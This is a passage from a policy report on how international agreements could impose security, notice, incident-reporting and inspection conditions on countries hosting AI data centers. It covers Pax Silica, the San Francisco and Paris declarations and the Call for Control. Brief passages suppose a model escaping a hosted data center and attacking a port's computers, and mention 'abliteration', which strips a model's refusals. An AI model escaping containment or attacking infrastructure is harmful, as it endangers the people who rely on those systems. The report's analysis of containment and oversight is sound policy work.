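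Hosts could put condition (d), on inspections, in an **additional protocol**, a separate treaty that is attached to an existing one and binds only the states that ratify it. American opposition to the condition would then not stop other countries from adopting it. The preamble to the Framework Convention allows for "further instruments to address specific issues", and the Council has used protocols in this way before. Negotiators of its 2001 Cybercrime Convention could not agree to ban racist material online because of concerns about free speech, which were strong in the United States. They put the ban in a protocol in 2003, and the United States later joined the convention without joining the protocol.

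The second cybercrime protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022, covers a subject closer to hosting. It allows investigators in one country to order a service provider in another to hand over information about a subscriber, although a party may opt out of this. Condition (d) also requires access to a company's customer records, but it should be legally simpler because the inspectors and the data center would be in the same country.

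A hosting protocol could contain all four conditions, apply to unreleased models and set up its own peer review. It would still have to leave out national defence and show some connection with the Council's work on rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments may also see little point in adding a protocol to a treaty that most signatories have not ratified.

Time is the larger obstacle. The second cybercrime protocol opened for signature more than four and a half years after negotiations began in September 2017. If talks on hosting started in mid-2027 and took as long, a hosting protocol would open for signature in early 2032, and national parliaments would still have to approve it. An OECD recommendation could be ready about three years earlier.

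Article 22 allows parties to give wider protection than the treaty requires, and the explanatory report applies this to future binding agreements as well as national laws. Host states such as Norway, Canada and the UK could therefore agree on inspections among themselves without waiting for the Council or asking the other signatories.

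## Pax Silica and other deals led by the United States

A few states can also agree on hosting conditions outside any standing organization, in what diplomats call a plurilateral deal. The United States is well placed to lead one because American companies design most of the advanced chips and run many of the data centers. Its main plurilateral initiative on AI is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to energy and data centers. The participants include the United Arab Emirates and India, which are not members of the Network, the G7, the OECD or the Council of Europe.

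### From seven signatories to twenty-five

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding *Pax Silica Declaration* at the launch, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. In the declaration, they encourage partnerships on frontier models, computing power and energy, among other things, and seek to build "trusted information networks", which include data centers.

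In the passage most relevant to hosting, signatories recognize the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" for protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". The word "respective" limits this considerably, because each government enforces the rules it already has, and a host with no security rules for AI data centers would have nothing to enforce.

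Qatar and the UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and India joined in February. The Netherlands took part in the launch but did not sign until June. It is home to ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that print advanced chips.

Greece, Finland and Sweden had already joined Pax Silica on their own when the European Commission urged EU governments to sign as a bloc, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were strongly in favour. France called the initiative an attempt to "colonize" Europe. France and several other states asked who would govern Pax Silica, how it related to the G7, and whether it would limit the EU's freedom over export controls and investment screening, according to NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China*. The Commission signed for the EU in late June. Stratfor's *EU, U.S.,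 China* (2026) gives the date as 23 June, while the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) is dated 25 June.

France's question about investment screening matters to hosts because screening is one stage at which they can attach conditions to a project. Signatories say they will enhance "investment security", which here mostly means monitoring Chinese investment. A host that used screening to obtain inspection rights from an American operator would be applying the same measure to a partner. The declaration does not prohibit this, but Washington would probably object.

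By August the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The two figures agree if Taiwan takes part but has not signed. Of the five countries that rank best in the Carnegie cost model, assuming a one-year delay at an American site, only Canada has not signed.

At the June summit, 35 governments signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which ITIF says is about wider access to AI, faster development and deployment, and better digital infrastructure. The statement is meant to spread the technology more than to guard it, so signing it is poor evidence that a government would accept security conditions. The table compares the two texts with a third, from November.

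| Text | First signed | Signatories | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 25 by August 2026, including the EU | Named among the trusted networks that signatories want to build |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Related digital infrastructure is one of its subjects |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Not named, though its definition of critical infrastructure could include them |

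### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, had convened them. Tulsa Today, a local news site, carries the full text and the State Department's introduction. Both use the term "super intelligence", or SI. According to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*, this has been the US government's term for AI since President Trump renamed it by executive order. For some participants, according to a footnote, the term means artificial intelligence.

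The ten governments agreed on two categories of things to protect. The first is sensitive technologies, meaning the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. A technology qualifies if its theft or transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the participants, or if its misuse could seriously threaten the participants' economic or national security.

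Unreleased model weights fit this description well, because they are a kind of software and a hostile government that stole them could gain the advantages listed. Under the Hiroshima code, each developer judges how much protection its weights need, whereas here ten governments treat the theft of weights as a threat to all of them. However, a government that wanted to leave weights out could argue that a finished model is the product of an AI supply chain and not something "essential" to it.

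The second category, critical infrastructure, consists of the physical and digital systems that support AI supply chains and on which the participants' security, economies and essential services depend. The examples include ports, networks for moving goods and messages, "the ICT [information and communication technology] and energy infrastructure that their operations depend on", and the digital platforms used to coordinate them. Read strictly, "their" refers to the ports and networks, so a container port's power supply is a clearer example than a data center that trains models.

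A data center could still fall under the general definition. That would be easy to argue for one that runs software for the host country's hospitals and banks, but harder for one that only trains models for a foreign developer, because nobody in the host country depends on it from day to day. Yet the training site is where a thief would find the most valuable unreleased weights. The December declaration named data centers, so the drafters of the later November text could have named them too.

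The San Francisco declaration does not address model safety, such as testing models before release or keeping them under human control. It lists disruption, degradation, hostile control and exposure of data as harms to infrastructure. A month earlier, the G7 ministers had discussed models that might behave dangerously. If a model escaped from a hosted data center and attacked a port's computers, the declaration would cover the damage to the port but not the failure at the data center.

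Nor does the declaration require any government to pass a law, file a report or meet a deadline. The signatories affirm that protecting these things is "a shared endeavor" and resolve to establish working groups. They do not name the groups in the text. The State Department's introduction proposes five:

- pro-innovation policy frameworks;
- use of AI in key sectors;
- supply chain cooperation;
- safe harbors and supply chain security hubs;
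- AI security and resilience.

The participants discussed what these groups could deliver over the next six months, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM's report *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The first results might therefore appear around May 2027.

More European countries may join. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would sign within days. It appears that no signatures from them were announced by the end of November, and on 25 November a Chinese state newspaper still counted the United States and nine others. The Bloomberg report did not include the European Commission among the expected signatories, although the Commission had signed the December text. For now the United Kingdom is the only European host in the group.

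### Security and "pro-innovation" policy

The security and resilience group is the natural place to agree on condition (a), the minimum standard for protecting weights. WAM reports that at the retreat, the Emirati official Omran Sharaf discussed "end-to-end security for superintelligence models" with the president of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. He also talked to executives of The Boring Company, which digs tunnels, about protecting infrastructure against asymmetric threats. His government has had practical reasons to ask about such protection since the Iranian strikes in March.

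The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended that the United States work through multilateral and standard-setting bodies to strengthen the security of AI data centers. Members of the group could adopt a standard from those bodies instead of writing their own, and decide which sites must meet it.

Condition (c), on incident reports, also suits this group. The November declaration provides most of a definition of an incident, listing theft of sensitive technology, disruption or hostile control of infrastructure, and exposure of data. Members would have to add the 72-hour deadline and specify who reports to whom.

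The United States has also been negotiating with China on how to tell each other about serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism for this in September, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. If the US administration is willing to warn China about such incidents, it would find it awkward to argue that a partner hosting an American data center needs no warning.

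By contrast, the policy frameworks group is likely to push against conditions (b) and (d), which add a duty before training starts and give officials a right to enter the building. The AI Opportunity Partnership between the United States and India already focuses on "pro-innovation regulation" and digital infrastructure, according to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*. Governments that use the term "pro-innovation" usually want fewer duties on developers and faster approvals.

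Suppose the security group recommended that an inspector certify each large site before it starts operating, while the policy group recommended that governments remove such approvals. A developer facing a three-month wait for certification could cite the policy group's recommendation to argue against the requirement, and many would because delays are expensive.

Mutual recognition could reconcile the two groups on condition (a). Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that democracies simplify approvals by recognizing one another's safety tests, and that they create a shared fast track for screening investments from allied countries. The same approach could work for data center security. If all ten governments accepted one assessment of an operator's design, a company building in Britain, Australia and India would need one assessment instead of three. A common standard would then save time,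 which the policy group wants.

Recognition would not make conditions (b) and (d) workable. It saves little work, because a developer has to give notice of each training run and inspectors have to visit each site. The policy group would probably oppose both conditions.

A third group, on "safe harbors" and security hubs, could help or hinder the package. The State Department's announcement does not define "safe harbor". In law, a safe harbor usually protects a company from liability if it meets a stated standard, and operators might accept condition (a) in exchange for that protection. But since the term appears next to "hubs", it could also mean special zones for trusted companies. Host governments would then need to make sure their own inspectors could still get in.

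Condition (d) depends heavily on who decides when access is "undue". The signatories had hostile governments in mind. But the White House had asked American companies in September to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, so Washington can be guarded even with a close ally.

A rule that the US Commerce Department released on the day of the signing might help hosts indirectly. According to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026), the rule is meant to stop companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern from using advanced American chips through data centers in third countries. An operator can hardly comply without knowing who its customers are, so it would have to keep much of the information that inspectors would see under condition (d). A host could request the records that the operator prepares for Washington, which would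 meet about half of condition (d) with little extra work for anyone.

### The bilateral deal with the United Arab Emirates

The United States also negotiates with host countries one at a time. In May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership that included plans for a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology company, would build the campus, and American companies would use much of its capacity. OpenAI and its partners chose the campus for their Stargate UAE project.

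The published security terms give little detail. The White House said in May 2025 that the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and prevent the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements, which the announcement did not specify.

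These terms are the reverse of the test package, because the UAE is the host but has mainly accepted conditions from the country that supplies the chips. Reports on where the chips are and who uses them would go to Washington. The public terms do not give the Emirati government a right to be notified of a training run or to inspect an American company's servers. It may have secured such rights privately, and because G42 is based in the UAE, it has many informal ways to find out what happens on the campus.

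A bilateral deal is quick to negotiate, and the United States can enforce it strongly by holding back the next shipment of chips. Its main weakness as a model for other hosts is that its terms are secret. Britain or Australia cannot tell whether the UAE accepted stricter or looser terms than they would. A developer can therefore tell British officials that the UAE asks for less, and they have no text to check this against.

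The US government could also spread common terms through its export support. In April 2026 the Commerce Department opened applications for the American AI Exports Program, in which consortia of American companies compete for federal help in selling packages of chips, models and infrastructure abroad (CNAS, *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution*, 2026). Some of the new financing comes through the Export-Import Bank. The government could require every package that receives support to meet condition (a), much as participants in the OECD's export credit arrangement attach terms to their own loans. CNAS thinks the program's success may depend on how well it answers foreign buyers' demands for control over their own AI, and a right to inspect the data center would be one way to meet those demands.

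### Designs for a broader coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues regard Pax Silica as a good first step but see few signs of how Washington will carry it out. They also suspect that, on data centers, the administration is mainly interested in the Gulf. They propose an informal network of democracies in which different groups of members would handle different subjects. For instance, countries with strong AI security institutes would do joint safety research, while the G7 or the OECD would deal with tax competition.

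Their plan includes common standards for incident reporting, which would cover condition (c), and common rules on transparency and outside testing. For condition (a), they propose giving members preferential access to chips in return for maintaining shared standards, for example on data center security. President Biden's AI diffusion rule had also given countries different levels of access, depending partly on their security relationship with the United States, but Washington imposed that rule. The Carnegie researchers think a version negotiated with allies would last longer.

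This trade provides the incentive that the San Francisco Declaration lacks. However, a loose network has no secretariat or examiners to decide whether a member still meets the standard, so that decision would presumably fall to the United States, which controls the chips. Hosts would then be accepting American judgment of their sites with no right of appeal. The researchers advise countries to be wary of locking themselves in too early, and their proposals do not include notice of training runs or a host's right to inspect.

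They also want a different membership. They think the United States should work with the Gulf states but avoid relying on them too heavily, because of those states' close ties to China, their interest in AI for surveillance and the danger of war. Gulf countries also have less electricity than larger partners. Together they generated a little over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 1,900 in India. A coalition on this plan would have Canada near its center and the UAE at its edge, the reverse of Pax Silica.

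CNAS (2025) suggested starting with the closest allies, using AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, to make Australia and the United Kingdom the first two trusted partners in frontier AI. It would negotiate separate agreements with Brazil and India. AUKUS members already share some of their most sensitive military technology, including nuclear submarine propulsion. American officials might accept an Australian inspector with a security clearance even though they would refuse most others, so condition (d) could have a better chance in this group than in Pax Silica. But the group would include only two foreign hosts, so it would do little to stop developers from going elsewhere.

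At the closed lunch during the Évian summit on 17 June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) bases this account on two people who spoke anonymously to CNBC, and adds that Canada responded favourably. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international testing forum. Nobody made a binding commitment.

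Common conditions would be much easier to introduce with the developers' support. Both companies have a strong interest in condition (a), since any stolen weights would be theirs, and complying with one set of rules would cost them less than complying with ten. They have less reason to want foreign inspectors. A coalition led by their home government would probably produce rules they could accept, which gives a host a reason to join the drafting early.

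Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026) make the newest proposal in *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem*, published by the law and policy forum Just Security on 30 November. They look to global partnerships to solve data center problems inside the United States. They also argue that American technology companies and politicians must rebuild public trust in AI at home if the country is to keep its edge over China.

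San Francisco, where the ten governments signed their declaration, and neighbouring Oakland both approved temporary bans on new data centers in October, and Oakland has extended its ban to October 2027, as Maxwell reports. Such opposition gives foreign hosts more bargaining power, because a company that cannot build at home has less room to refuse conditions abroad. The effect is probably modest so far, because a developer turned away in California is more likely to try Texas than Finland.

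### Objections and replies

Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, considers Pax Silica the best-placed plurilateral initiative for maintaining American technological leadership, though he lists critics' complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused, too centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership. He values its hub-and-spoke design, in which all members sign a common declaration and the United States then makes separate agreements with each. This lets Washington draw on what each partner does best, such as refining minerals or packaging chips.

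This is a reasonable defence for supply chains, where the partners contribute different things, but hosting conditions only work if all the partners apply the same ones. If each host negotiates its own terms with Washington, developers can still seek better terms from one host by threatening to build in another.

Neither declaration is binding, and neither provides for the reviews, reports or complaints that would make this matter less by letting members check one another's conduct. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, an analysis the Madrid think tank published before the EU joined, calls the founding text a declaration of intent that creates no new instruments. In its reading, the initiative separates "allies", who help to build the supply chain and would have priority in a crisis, from "clients", who can buy American technology on terms set in Washington. Losing ally status could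 be a real penalty for a host that neglected security. But the United States would decide when to apply it, and would have little reason to punish a host for waiving inspections that the United States never wanted.

Bean concedes that there are few tangible results. He mentions a training initiative with Stanford University and a pilot project to modernize ports and customs, starting in Panama. The port project could be somewhat useful to hosts because its real-time tracking of goods might help enforce export controls on AI chips. A government could also use the data to count the chips arriving at a site, which would help it check how large a training run was possible there. Bean wanted concrete investments and projects by Pax Silica's first anniversary in December 2026. The San Francisco Declaration, signed a month before the anniversary, is another statement of principles.

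Canada's absence from Pax Silica is hard to justify. It has abundant hydroelectric power and ranks among the most competitive hosts in the Carnegie model. It attended the launch as a guest, along with Taiwan, the EU and the OECD. In the group's defense, membership has grown quickly, and the EU was also a guest until June. India's case also suggests that the criteria are flexible. The Elcano Royal Institute attributed India's initial exclusion to its lack of frontier chip capabilities, but India joined a little over two months after the launch.

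Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said on 16 November that AI was "a shared asset of humanity" and that countries should not form exclusive groupings, Tseng reports. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that excluding China will raise costs and slow innovation, and that a few countries cannot define AI governance for everyone.

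The State Department said at the launch that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any one country, according to VOA, and neither declaration mentions China. That assurance is less convincing because the Commerce Department issued its rule on Chinese companies on the day of the signing. Hosts that trade heavily with China have to take seriously the objection that Pax Silica is a bloc against it. China's 2023 restrictions on gallium and germanium exports showed that it could use its control of minerals as leverage. A government might therefore find it safer to adopt the same security standard through the OECD, where doing so would look like ordinary regulation rather than joining a bloc.

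American-led deals can also provoke local opposition, as in the Philippines. The government there has agreed to develop an industrial hub under Pax Silica in New Clark City, about two hours from Manila, on a site the size of roughly 3,000 football fields. According to government estimates, the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. Maxwell, drawing on a New York Times report, writes that more than 70 organizations have formed a network against the hub and tens of thousands of people have joined protests. Opponents fear that it will cause water and electricity shortages and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

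Bean acknowledges "early stumbles" at the Philippine hub but sees it as a good platform for partnerships in logistics, minerals and chip packaging. This argument covers the supply chain benefits but doesn't address the protesters' complaints. The Philippine government could still use planning conditions to limit water use or protect Ayta land, though it would have had more leverage to set them before it promised the hub to Washington.

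## Declarations and partnerships convened by France, Canada and the UK

In autumn 2026, governments other than the US government started four initiatives on AI safety. Canada called a meeting of ministers on 18 September, and Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal at the United Nations three days later. Britain and Canada renewed a security partnership in October, and France gathered governments and AI companies to sign a declaration on 9 November. The resulting texts cover model safety, which the San Francisco Declaration leaves out, but none mentions data centers.

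### Canada's meeting and the "technology stability board"

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened the September meeting, but it is unclear who came. The British and Canadian governments later described the attendees as "like-minded ministers" in a statement carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer (2026). Solomon said they were G20 ministers, according to Karadeglija. The difference matters because the G20 includes China, Saudi Arabia and the United States. Canada does not appear to have published a list of participants or an agreed text.

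Solomon was also promoting a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested modelling such a body on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 founded the FSB in 2009 to monitor the global financial system. It has a small secretariat in Basel. Its recommendations are not binding, but its members agree to peer reviews of their financial rules.

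Peer review would be more useful to hosts than another body that tests models, since the institutes already test them. Members could examine whether each host enforces its security rules at data centers. But no government has set up the board, and Canada's commitment to it is uncertain. When reporters asked Solomon on 23 September whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to proposed chatbot rules at home, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. He also claimed a "very leading" role in funding, because Canada is investing $150 million in AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer systems.

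### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal at UN headquarters in New York. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and should give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
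- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and help every region obtain expertise.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross "capability thresholds".

Twenty-two leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. No companies signed. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

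The list of signatories covers potential host countries better than those absences suggest. It includes the United Arab Emirates, Finland and Canada, three of the four countries that overtake the United States in the Carnegie cost model when an American site runs a year late. India, the fourth, did not sign. Norway and Iceland, which are not represented in the G7, also signed. But signing committed these governments to little, because the Call is not binding and contains no thresholds or testing regime. The UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration eight weeks later without having to give anything up.

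The request to share incident reports partly matches condition (c), but governments can share only incidents they know about, so each host would first need to require operators to report them.

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors enter nuclear sites under agreements with the states where the sites are. An AI institution built the same way would need similar consent from hosts, which brings this request closer to condition (d) than anything in the G7's code. It differs from condition (d) in that the inspectors would work for an international body rather than the host.

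The thresholds in the Call are less useful for condition (b) because they are based on capabilities, which evaluators can test only once a model is at least partly trained, whereas a developer can estimate the number of operations in a training run before it starts. If states met only after a model had shown a dangerous ability, its weights would already be in a data center. A host that wanted earlier warning would still have to require notice of the run.

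UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call and urged governments to explore the institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). He also encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to work with the UN's scientific panel on AI, which had just published a brief on loss of human control. The Call has no follow-up procedure beyond staying open to new signatures. The UN General Assembly could create a new body without American consent, since no country has a veto there, but that body would still need hosts to let its inspectors in.

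### Britain and Canada on security standards

The October partnership between the British and Canadian governments builds on one they formed in May 2024 to study AI safety. Neither the United States nor any company is a party to it. Under the terms published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the two countries plan to develop "interoperable standards to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". They will also identify subjects for common international standards later.

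Two standards are interoperable if meeting one counts, at least largely, as meeting the other, even if they are worded differently. The partners have not said they will apply this to data centers, but it could work there. Officials would compare the two countries' security requirements and agree which ones are equivalent, so that each country could recognize the other's assessments. If the partners published the comparison, a country such as Norway or Australia could match its rules to it without joining the partnership or reopening the negotiation.

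Britain published a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI in January 2025 and took it to ETSI, a European standards organization with members around the world, which issued a technical specification based on it a few months later. A hosting standard developed the same way would have staff and a revision procedure behind it, both of which the partnership lacks. But the British code sets a baseline for ordinary organizations, and condition (a) would need something much stricter if the standard is meant to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

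Britain and Canada plan to share information through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence and cooperate on cybersecurity. In June 2026 they jointly urged organizations to act on the cyber risks of AI. Their channels would suit the most sensitive parts of an incident report, such as how thieves reached a set of model weights and which government employed them, because officials could pass these details on without publishing anything that would help the next attacker.

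Finland, France, Japan and the UAE could adopt the public standard but would not see those reports, so a wider hosting agreement would need a second channel, probably for less detailed reports. The United States is outside the partnership but belongs to the Five Eyes, so Britain and Canada could warn Washington about a theft at an American-run site through officials who already share secrets. The partnership's terms set no deadline for such warnings.

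Under the rest of the agreement, the partners will regularly share information on frontier capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. These would build on the British institute's testing work and help a host understand which models need the most protection.

### The scientists' letter on containment

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter about AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. They want an international body to oversee standards for containment, or keeping a model from reaching computers it should not access. The body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public. The signatories want developers and testers to adopt strict containment standards immediately and initially isolate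 advanced models from outside networks, bdnews24 (2026) reports.

The registry resembles condition (c), except that reports would go to an international body. Containment is not in the test package. It overlaps with condition (a), though, because cutting a model's connections to the internet also makes it harder for a thief to copy the weights. The operator controls many of those connections. A host could require isolation in a site's permit and send an engineer to check the cables, while a foreign regulator would have to trust the company's description.

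The signatories consider voluntary commitments inadequate. In September, six large American AI and chip companies had accepted voluntary safety measures in an accord with the White House that has no formal enforcement mechanism. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said a few days before the letter appeared that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. A government could agree with LeCun and still want a containment standard, since standards are a normal remedy for bad engineering. Virkkunen's objection is a bigger obstacle for hosts, because a Commission that considers its existing law sufficient is unlikely to sponsor a new one.

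### Who signed the Paris declaration

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people on 9 November, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. The meeting followed up on the lunch that leaders and AI executives held at the G7 summit in Évian. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign the declaration. China, Google and Meta did not sign it either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

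The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom in a version dated the next day. All three took part in the meeting, so they may have signed late or been listed only because they attended. Stanciuc still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November.

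Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face are among the nine companies on both lists. The Canadian list adds a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI, and four civil society groups. Microsoft is the only one of the largest cloud operators that signed. Amazon, Google and Oracle are on neither list. The French presidency described the declaration as the first to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Companies had already made joint safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, so the newer element is that governments and developers signed the same text.

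### What the signatories promised in Paris

Their first commitment is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This goes further than the Network has gone, since its participants could not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be.

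The commitment to independent evaluation is weaker than the headlines suggested. Developers promise to support evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. An American developer could cite the second condition if the US government again asked it to withhold a model from a foreign institute.

The second commitment, on responsibility, contains the most useful sentence for a host country. Signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize, under those authorities' oversight and throughout a model's lifecycle. That presumably includes training, which the Council of Europe convention mostly exempts. If France adopted a standard for protecting unreleased weights, it could argue that OpenAI and Microsoft had already promised to follow it in France. The companies could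 reply that a *safety* standard does not cover building security, or that the competent authority for an American model is American, and the declaration does not settle either point.

Developers also promise mechanisms to restrict, pause or fully shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The text does not specify who may order a shutdown or whether anyone outside the company will test the mechanism. A host could name the official who can order a shutdown and require a demonstration before a site opens. It could also cut the site's electricity as a last resort, although on-site generators would limit this. None of these measures would stop a copy of the model already outside the site.

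In other promises about their own organizations, developers recognize the need for real-time monitoring, internal attacks on their models to find weaknesses, and reporting lines that protect researchers. They also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Governments recognize the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

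The third commitment covers incident reporting and early warnings. Governments and companies want to agree on how to classify incidents and to share timely information on serious cyber incidents, failures of control and other "material precursor signals of serious harm". A theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone fits this wording well, whereas the OECD would class it as a hazard. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of improving these arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and they set no deadline.

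Governments also commit to offer confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without retaliation. A guard or technician at the site could use such a channel to report a skipped inspection that both the host government and the operator want to hide. The channel would therefore need to accept reports about the host government too, preferably through an office independent of the ministry seeking the investment.

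The table sets the main commitments from the autumn's texts against the test package.

| Commitment | Match with the test package | Host powers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Interoperable security standards (UK-Canada) | (a), if the partners include data centers | Yes, to impose the standard on operators |
| Compliance with national safety standards (Paris) | (a), if a host adopts one for weights | Yes, to write and enforce it |
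| Sharing of serious incidents (all three texts, in different forms) | (c), without the 72 hours | Yes, to require reports from operators |
| International institution to enable verification (Call for Control) | (d), in part | Yes, to admit inspectors |
| Independent evaluation of models (Call for Control, Paris) | None | No, if the developer cooperates |
| Shutdown mechanisms (Paris) | None | Only to test them or order their use |
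| Protection of whistleblowers (Paris) | None, but it could expose breaches of all four | Yes, to protect workers at the site |

Condition (b) has no match. The closest match to condition (d) in Paris is the word "verification", which Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists among the areas that need immediate results. The Canadian version omits the word, and neither version commits to giving officials access to a site.

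The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Libnanews (2026) points out that the Élysée's communiqué also gives no timetable or sanctions. The declaration is still open to new signatories, so its membership may grow before anyone has built the repository.

### Britain's G20 year

The United Kingdom will chair the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that he would make AI central to its presidency. His government wants to advance international standards with help from the AI Security Institute, and to promote uses of AI such as treating cancer and dementia. It has not published a plan for data centers.

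The G20 would bring in India, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, which compete or might compete for data center sites. Britain could also invite the UAE, which has attended several recent summits as a guest. Because the G20 founded the FSB, it would be a natural sponsor for Canada's technology stability board. However, the G20 works by consensus and includes both the United States and China. Western officials would be reluctant to discuss protecting data centers from Chinese espionage with Chinese officials present, so condition (a) is a poor subject for the G20. A common definition of a serious incident looks more achievable, especially since the United States and China have been discussing their own emergency mechanism.

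Britain would have to manage this while the United States chairs the G7. Even governments that favour cooperation disagree about how uniform it should be. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment after the Paris meeting but stressed that states could oversee models in different ways. Japan may therefore prefer joint testing to identical hosting conditions.

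### Speed, staff and computing power

The Paris declaration came 52 days after Solomon's meeting, whereas an OECD recommendation on hosting might take two years or more. The governments moved quickly partly because they left out inspections, numerical thresholds and deadlines, which are harder to agree on. Negotiating those would slow down a declaration too, but American objections would not stop it, because the United States has no vote in the group.

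The lack of a secretariat will first cause problems for the evaluation repository, because someone has to collect the results, decide what is too sensitive to publish and follow up with companies that send nothing. The Network or the OECD could do this, but neither is required to. Monitoring hosting conditions would take considerably more staff, since checking whether a government has waived an inspection is more work than posting a test result.

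Computing power is the more serious weakness. Carnegie's estimate of the American share implies that the signatories together had at most a quarter of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025. They probably had much less, because China and other countries outside the group held part of that quarter. The signatories cannot impose terms on most of the sites where companies train frontier models today.

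The signatories have more influence over future sites. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the Call for Control and the Paris declaration. Canada and Finland are strong competitors for new sites, and Norway has plentiful hydropower. The Netherlands has less to offer because of long waits for grid connections. France signed only the Paris declaration, but in February 2025 it announced €109 billion of planned AI investment, much of it for data centers. If these countries set the same security standard, a developer looking for a northern European site would have fewer places to avoid it. However, Sweden has signed neither text, and the UAE has not signed the one that companies joined.

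## How an agreed text becomes a condition at a data center

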